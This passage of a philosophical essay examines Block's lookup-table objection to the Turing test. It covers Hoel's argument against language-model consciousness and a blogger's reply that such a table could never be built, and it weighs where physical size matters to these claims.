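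Size is also irrelevant to the claim that no mechanism could ever do what a person does. Von Neumann's reply to that claim required only that some finite network exist, and Aaronson's reply to Penrose requires only a finite table.

But few people who care about the Turing test defend it as a definition of thinking. McDermott reports a reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, any machine that does well in his game thinks. Block's table cannot refute this claim, because it is too large to exist in the actual world. A small machine that passed by simple tricks would refute it, and the size of Block's table does not rule out such a machine.

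A recent dispute about consciousness involves both kinds of claim. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that a scientific theory of consciousness must be testable against behaviour. He imagines replacing a language model with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. If a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table isn't, it makes different predictions about identical behaviour, which Hoel counts as a refutation. If it implies that both are conscious, it depends only on behaviour, so no test could count against it.

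In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta replies that nobody could observe such a table. The table for Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model, would take up 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. An unsigned answer under the post, evidently Hoel's, is that a theory refuted by a well-defined machine has a problem whether or not anyone can build the machine.

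That answer is reasonable as a claim about what a theory implies, since a theory's implications do not depend on how much memory anyone can build. But Hoel also says that his argument applies with more force to language models than to people, partly because the substitutes for a model are "actually constructible". The table is constructible only in principle. Block argued that a table for a person is also possible in principle, because human senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a lifetime. Hoel's case for treating people differently therefore has to rest on his other reasons, chiefly that people keep learning and deployed models do not.

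Size matters most when the question is about a machine that someone has built or might build. If a machine has passed a long and varied test, physical law is enough to show that it is not a complete table, and its designers' budget sets a much tighter limit on how much it can have memorised. Forecasts of when such machines will arrive should ignore designs that no foreseeable technology could produce, and anyone deciding what to build also has to consider the cost.
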